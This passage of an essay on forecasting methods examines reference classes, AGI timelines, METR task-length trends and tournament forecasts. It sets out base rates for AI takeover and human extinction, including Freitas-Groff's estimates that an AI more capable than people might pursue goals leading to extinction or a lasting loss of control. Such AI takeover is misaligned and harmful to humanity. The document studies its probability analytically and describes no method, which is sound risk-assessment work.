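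In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed dropping the term "outside view". He observed that people had stretched it to cover extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, averaging several models and even distrusting ideas that sound strange, although the evidence for the outside view came mostly from forecasts based on closely similar cases. He advised people to name the method they were actually using. Davidson says in a note to his summary that he "slightly extends" Kahneman's term to include looser analogies, which supports Kokotajlo's complaint. Flyvbjerg's results for railways are good evidence for comparing a new railway with hundreds of finished ones, but much weaker evidence for comparing AGI with the Neolithic Revolution.

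### How forecasts of AI progress fared

It is too early to check Davidson's forecast for 2036, but one of his inputs has already proved too low. His conservative assumption was that the most expensive training run by 2036 would use $100 million of computation. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that training GPT-4 had cost more than that. Davidson's aggressive assumption was $100 billion. In one version of the model, switching from the conservative to the aggressive assumption raises the forecast from 7% to 13%.

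Forecasts of AI test scores also turned out too low. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned predictions from professional forecasters, who expected the best AI system in mid-2022 to score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, but it scored about 50%.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran a larger tournament in 2022, best known for its estimates of the risk of human extinction. In 2025 it published a follow-up on the questions whose deadlines had passed. The participants included subject specialists and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. The table gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the AI results that occurred.

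| Result by mid-2025 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of exam questions in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the specialists gave these results a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. Participants overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

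The specialists may just have been unlucky, but that is hard to believe of the superforecasters. The four results were related, since an advance in mathematical reasoning would help with both MATH and the Olympiad. But however closely related they are, four events can't be more likely to occur together than the least likely of them is to occur at all. The superforecasters' figures therefore imply a probability of at most 2.3% for the whole set, and the specialists' figures imply at most 8.6%.

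It is harder to tell whether the forecasters chose a bad reference class or adjusted badly from a good one. Suppose a forecaster starts from the usual rate of progress on AI tests, then raises her estimate because companies are spending far more on training. She could have reached the same number by starting from the rate of progress in periods of fast-growing spending and making no adjustment. The final probabilities don't show which she did, and it may not matter. Either way, the forecasters gave too little weight to something about AI in 2022. The growth of spending is a likely candidate, because Davidson also missed it in his conservative assumption.

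Slow forecasts also came from methods other than reference classes. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, an online post, criticizes Open Philanthropy for relying as late as 2020 on its researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimate that AGI was about 30 years away. Cotra based that estimate on a detailed model of how much computation AGI would need, which is closer to an inside view.

### Extrapolating trends

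Forecasters can also extend a trend in AI itself. The reference class problem still arises, even though the data are about AI and not about conjectures or farming. A forecaster who extends a trend treats the coming months as members of the same class as some past period, and she has to choose the period.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take skilled people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it reported that the best systems succeeded half the time at tasks of about an hour, and that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every four months in the most recent data. Reaching tasks of a working month, or 167 hours, would take about 7.4 doublings. That would happen in the middle of 2029 at the seven-month rate, or in the late summer of 2027 at the four-month rate.

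Both trends fit badly with Davidson's calendar-year model, in which every year without AGI lowers the probability that it will arrive the next year. If AI systems can do longer tasks each year, that probability should probably rise.

Task length is a limited guide to AGI. METR drew its tasks mainly from software work that a program can score, while Davidson's definition of AGI covers virtually every cognitive task, including work that is hard to specify or grade. Using progress on the first kind of task to predict progress on the rest requires a judgment about whether they are similar enough, which raises the reference class problem again.

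In 2021 Davidson thought there was reason to lower his near-term figures, because AI systems were not close to matching people at writing a novel, running a company or doing scientific research. Someone certain that AGI would not arrive before 2029 would have halved the calendar-year estimate for 2036, from 4.2% to 2.1%. The growth in task length that METR found is a reason to adjust upward. A forecaster who starts from Davidson's 8% today should probably finish well above it, but how far depends on whether she expects the next ten years to resemble the last two or the whole period since 1956.

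## Base rates for an AI catastrophe, and what to do when they conflict

Forecasters of transformative AI can look at other technologies that people set out to build. They have less evidence for forecasting an AI catastrophe, because humans have never gone extinct. Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), nevertheless collected dozens of base rates that might help to estimate the risk from AI more capable than people. His estimates of the probability that such an AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he chose and combined the base rates.

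He also estimated that AI would come to control between 5% and 60% of the resources now available to people. He expects the risk of an AI catastrophe, which includes a lasting loss of control, to fall between the two sets of figures.

### Known threats, new species and inventions

The table gives his estimates of the probability of extinction over fifty years for three reference classes.

| Reference class | Lowest | Weighted average | Highest |
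|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological attacks | 0% | 0.005% | 0.056% |
| Arrival of a more capable species | 0% | 6.7% | 67% |
| Inventions that could have seemed threatening | 0.61% | 3.9% | 6.3% |

The average for new species is more than a thousand times the average for known threats.

The figures for known threats come from physics and from extrapolating smaller disasters. The highest, 0.056%, rests on an estimate that bioterrorism has about a 1 in 90,000 chance each year of killing eight billion people. Freitas-Groff thinks this class probably understates the danger from AI, because it is hard to kill everyone by accident and an AI might pursue goals that lead to human extinction. But he admits the class could also overstate the danger, since it includes only threats that scientists have found solid enough to estimate.

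The base rate for extinctions caused by a new species depends on which species are in the reference class. About half of all species of large animals died out shortly after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven species of great ape, so the average across all eight is 6.25%. If the class is all 450 or so species of primate, the average drops to 0.11%. Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class would favour humans alone, but that class has only one member.

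The base rate also depends on whether time is measured in years or in computation. Humans took thousands of years to wipe out the large animals, so a newcomer moving at their pace would do almost nothing in fifty years. But an AI might perform as much computation in fifty years as all human brains have in history, and by that measure it would have time to do everything humans did. Freitas-Groff gave some weight to both measures.

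For inventions, he went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could construct a story about extinction. None of them caused one, so the estimate depends entirely on how many he counted and on the prior. He used a relative of Laplace's rule that starts from half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure, instead of one of each. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the probability that the next one causes extinction is:

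1 / (2n + 2)

Counting nine broad categories of invention gives about 5.0%, and counting 81 single inventions gives 0.61%. A third method gives 6.3%. It assumes that the share of past inventions that would have looked threatening equals the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly describe as extinction risks. The highest estimate is about ten times the lowest, although all three are based on the same history. One count might list the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb separately, while another puts both under nuclear weapons.

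The clean record also rules out less than it may seem to. If each of nine categories had carried a 40% chance of extinction, humanity would still have had a 1% chance of surviving them all. And any list of past inventions would show no extinctions, because if one had killed everyone, nobody would be left to compile the list.

### Reference class tennis

Critics of the outside view complain that it ends in "reference-class tennis", the kind of stalemate Yudkowsky described. Someone who fears AI can cite the extinction of the mammoths, while someone who doesn't can cite how rarely large asteroids hit Earth.

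Freitas-Groff finds this objection informative but not very damaging. He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of estimates still indicates a reasonable range, and that comparing classes shows which one a person must rely on to reach a high or low probability. In his results, the probability rises with the weight given to what humans did to other animals.

That last point is his best. Two people who disagree about a bare 5% have little to discuss, but two people who disagree about whether AI resembles a new species can compare the ways it does and doesn't. The spread of estimates is less useful, because it depends on which reference classes he included. His figures for serious product defects, one of his lesser classes, include both 58.5%, the share of American car models recalled within fifty years, and 0.02%, the share of meat, by weight, recalled in a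 year. Adding more natural disasters to the collection would lower the average even if we had learned nothing new about AI.

The method of averaging matters too. Across all his fifty-year estimates for extinction, the weighted arithmetic mean is 3.8% and the geometric mean is 0.03%. The largest numbers dominate the arithmetic mean, while the geometric mean gives equal importance to equal ratios. For example, the arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, and the geometric mean is about 0.1%. Even someone who accepted all his classes and weights would have to choose between two answers that differ by a factor of more than 100.

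### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) conclude that governments should set such numbers aside. They argue that a government owes people a justification for restricting what they may do, and that a probability cannot provide one unless the forecaster can explain where it came from. They identify three possible sources: past cases, a theory, and the forecaster's own judgment.

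Narayanan and Kapoor find no past cases suitable for estimating a base rate of extinction caused by AI. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has pointed out that even a Greek exit from the euro would have belonged to several reference classes, such as failed negotiations and forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such an extinction is much further from anything on record. They think the fate of other animals is no evidence of whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

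A theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can estimate, partly from nuclear weapons tests, how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it.

When base rates conflict, forecasters have to rely on judgment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, for example, participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

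| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

These figures date from late 2022 and are best treated as historical. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, with money at stake, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if anyone deserves trust here, it is the superforecasters, because trained forecasters have generally done better than subject specialists. However, the tournament's specialists predicted AI progress more accurately than its superforecasters did. This weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' lower estimate of extinction risk, though it doesn't show that the specialists' estimate is right.

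Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't settle the matter either. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, one of whom never reports less than 1%. That forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold, but such events are so rare that the error barely affects her score. Telling the two apart with confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

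Hájek's point that there is no single correct reference class can't discredit forecasts of AI catastrophe by itself, because life insurers lack one too and nobody thinks they should stop using mortality tables. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and call the difference between insurance and AI forecasts "a matter of degree, not kind". They estimate that the choice of data might change a driver's calculated accident risk by 20%. The base rates from Freitas-Groff's classes differ by a factor of a thousand, and no insurer could set a premium from tables that differed so much. A spread that large is a good reason not to treat 3% as a measurement.

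It is an equally good reason not to treat 0.01% that way. Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons forecasters might overestimate the risk, such as that people who already worry about AI tend to take up forecasting. They don't discuss underestimates, because they think the people who want to restrict others' freedom have to make the case. That is a reasonable view of the burden of proof in a democracy, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a forecast about something that has never happened.

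### Acting on contested probabilities

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) responds to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that the worse an outcome would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it, which puts the burden of proof on those who would dismiss the risk.

Price considers the objection that nobody has well-grounded probabilities for AI risk. He compares the case with that of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned that cold weather would damage its seals. The engineers also had no large statistical trials to rely on. He argues that risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities drawn from experts' opinions, and that they can't avoid this when doing nothing is one of the options. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in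 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. That gap is about as wide as the one between Freitas-Groff's averages for known threats and new species.

This is a good answer to anyone who would ignore a risk until its probability is settled. But the comparison is limited, because *Challenger*'s engineers had designed the part they were worried about and could explain how it would fail, and Price grants that their expertise was unusually clear. He also considers the objection that his principle would forbid almost anything for which someone could describe a bad enough result. He replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor reject those estimates. His principle supports investigating the risk, but it gives much less guidance on how large a sacrifice to make, because that depends on whether the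 probability is nearer to 3% or to 0.01%.

### Reconciling forecasts

Some disagreements between forecasters can be resolved. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) describes a procedure for reconciling two statistical models that make different predictions about the same large population.

Suppose a hospital has two models that predict whether patients will be readmitted. The procedure first finds the patients for whom the two predictions differ by more than some tolerance. It divides them into those for whom model A gives the higher probability and those for whom model B does, and takes the larger group. Say this group has 1,000 patients, and model A's predictions for them average 30% while model B's average 10%. If the hospital then finds that 120 of them were readmitted, the true rate was 12%, and model A's average was 18 percentage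 points too high.

The hospital corrects model A by lowering its predictions for that group by 18 points. This reduces the model's average squared error for those patients by 0.18², or about 0.03. Then the hospital looks for the next group on which the models disagree. Every correction makes one of the models more accurate, and the error can't fall below zero, so the process has to stop. When it does, the two models agree about nearly everyone.

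The hospital uses the patients on whom the models disagree as the reference class and tests the models on them, so it doesn't have to decide in advance whether age or blood pressure matters more. Roth and Tolbert calculate that 34,000 cases are enough to bring two fairly accurate models' predictions within five percentage points of each other for 95% of people, with 95% confidence.

Two models can agree about a particular patient and both be wrong. They will also still disagree about a few patients. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) suggests that because there are so few, the hospital could send their cases to a panel of experts or give them the benefit of the doubt.

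The AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are forecasts for a single event, an AI catastrophe, so there is no group of cases in which to count outcomes. Even a fair number of comparable cases would not settle which forecast is right. If 100 civilizations like ours had independently developed advanced AI, the chance that all of them survived would be about 5% if the true risk were 3%, and about 68% if it were 0.38%. A hundred survivals would make the higher figure look doubtful, but we will have at most one. Asking a panel of experts doesn't help either, because the experts are the people who disagree.

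Forecasters could reconcile their predictions about smaller events, such as accidents with today's AI systems, which happen often enough to be counted, but they would then have to extrapolate from those accidents to extinction. Freitas-Groff tried such an extrapolation with a database of AI incidents. None of the statistical distributions he fitted to the data on deaths passed a goodness-of-fit test, and he considered the results for extinction uninformative.

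### Keeping the whole range

If no evidence will reconcile the estimates, a forecaster could decline to pick one and use an *imprecise probability*, which represents a person's credence with a set of probabilities instead of a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion and together represent what the person believes.

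Hájek takes the idea seriously but sees a difficulty with it. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that his credence in rain the next day was roughly 0.6, but that he couldn't give it to infinitely many decimal places. Replacing 0.6 with the interval from 0.5 to 0.7 seems more honest, but then he has two exact numbers to defend instead of one. He could spread a probability distribution over the interval, but that distribution would be exact as well. One reply, he said, is that these are only models of what goes on in someone's head and that we shouldn't take them too literally.

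In joint work, Hájek has also argued that rationality may sometimes require an imprecise probability. One reason is that the world may contain indeterminate chances, and someone who believes it does should have credences to match. For AI, a simpler reason is probably enough. The online essay *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that a single number leaves out the fact that we lack good reason to commit to it. Forecasters have done well with precise numbers in geopolitics, but the essay argues that this doesn't settle how precise anyone should be about much less familiar questions.

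A small example shows how far a range of probabilities can guide a decision. Suppose a government considers any estimate of the probability of extinction from 0.38% to 3% reasonable. It values avoiding extinction at 10,000 units, and can pay for a safety measure that would cut the probability by a tenth. The measure is worth 3.8 units if the probability is 0.38%, and 30 units if it is 3%.

| Cost of the measure | Worth it at 0.38%? | Worth it at 3%? |
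|---|---|---|
| 2 units | Yes | Yes |
| 10 units | No | Yes |
| 50 units | No | No |

The government should pay 2 units but not 50, and it can reach both conclusions without deciding whose forecast is right. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stricter test: they want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, so they would reject a measure that costs 2 units and only reduces the risk of extinction.

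At a price of 10 units, the range does not determine whether the government should pay. According to *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, when an action is permissible on some of the probabilities in the set but not on others, it is indeterminate whether the action is permissible. That may describe the government's position accurately, but the government still has to pay or not pay. A wider range also leaves more cases undecided. With Freitas-Groff's full range, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, the measure is worth anything from 0.1 to 167 units, and the range no longer settles the decision at any of the three prices. The reference class problem also returns, because someone has to decide which reference classes are reasonable enough to set the ends of the range.

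Some philosophers reject ranges altogether. Elga, in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, holds that a perfectly rational person would have precise credences even when the evidence is vague. Two bets show the difficulty with ranges. One pays £15 if it rains and loses £10 if it doesn't, and the other pays £15 if it stays dry and loses £10 if it rains. Someone whose credence in rain runs from 30% to 70% could turn down each bet, because each loses money on average at one end of her range. But taking both would earn her £5 whatever the weather.

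She can avoid the mistake by considering the two bets together, and a government could likewise plan its AI policies together. That is harder when the decisions come years apart and different ministers make them. The government could instead choose one probability, such as 1%, and use it every time. Its choices would then be consistent, but the range gives no reason to choose 1% over 2%.
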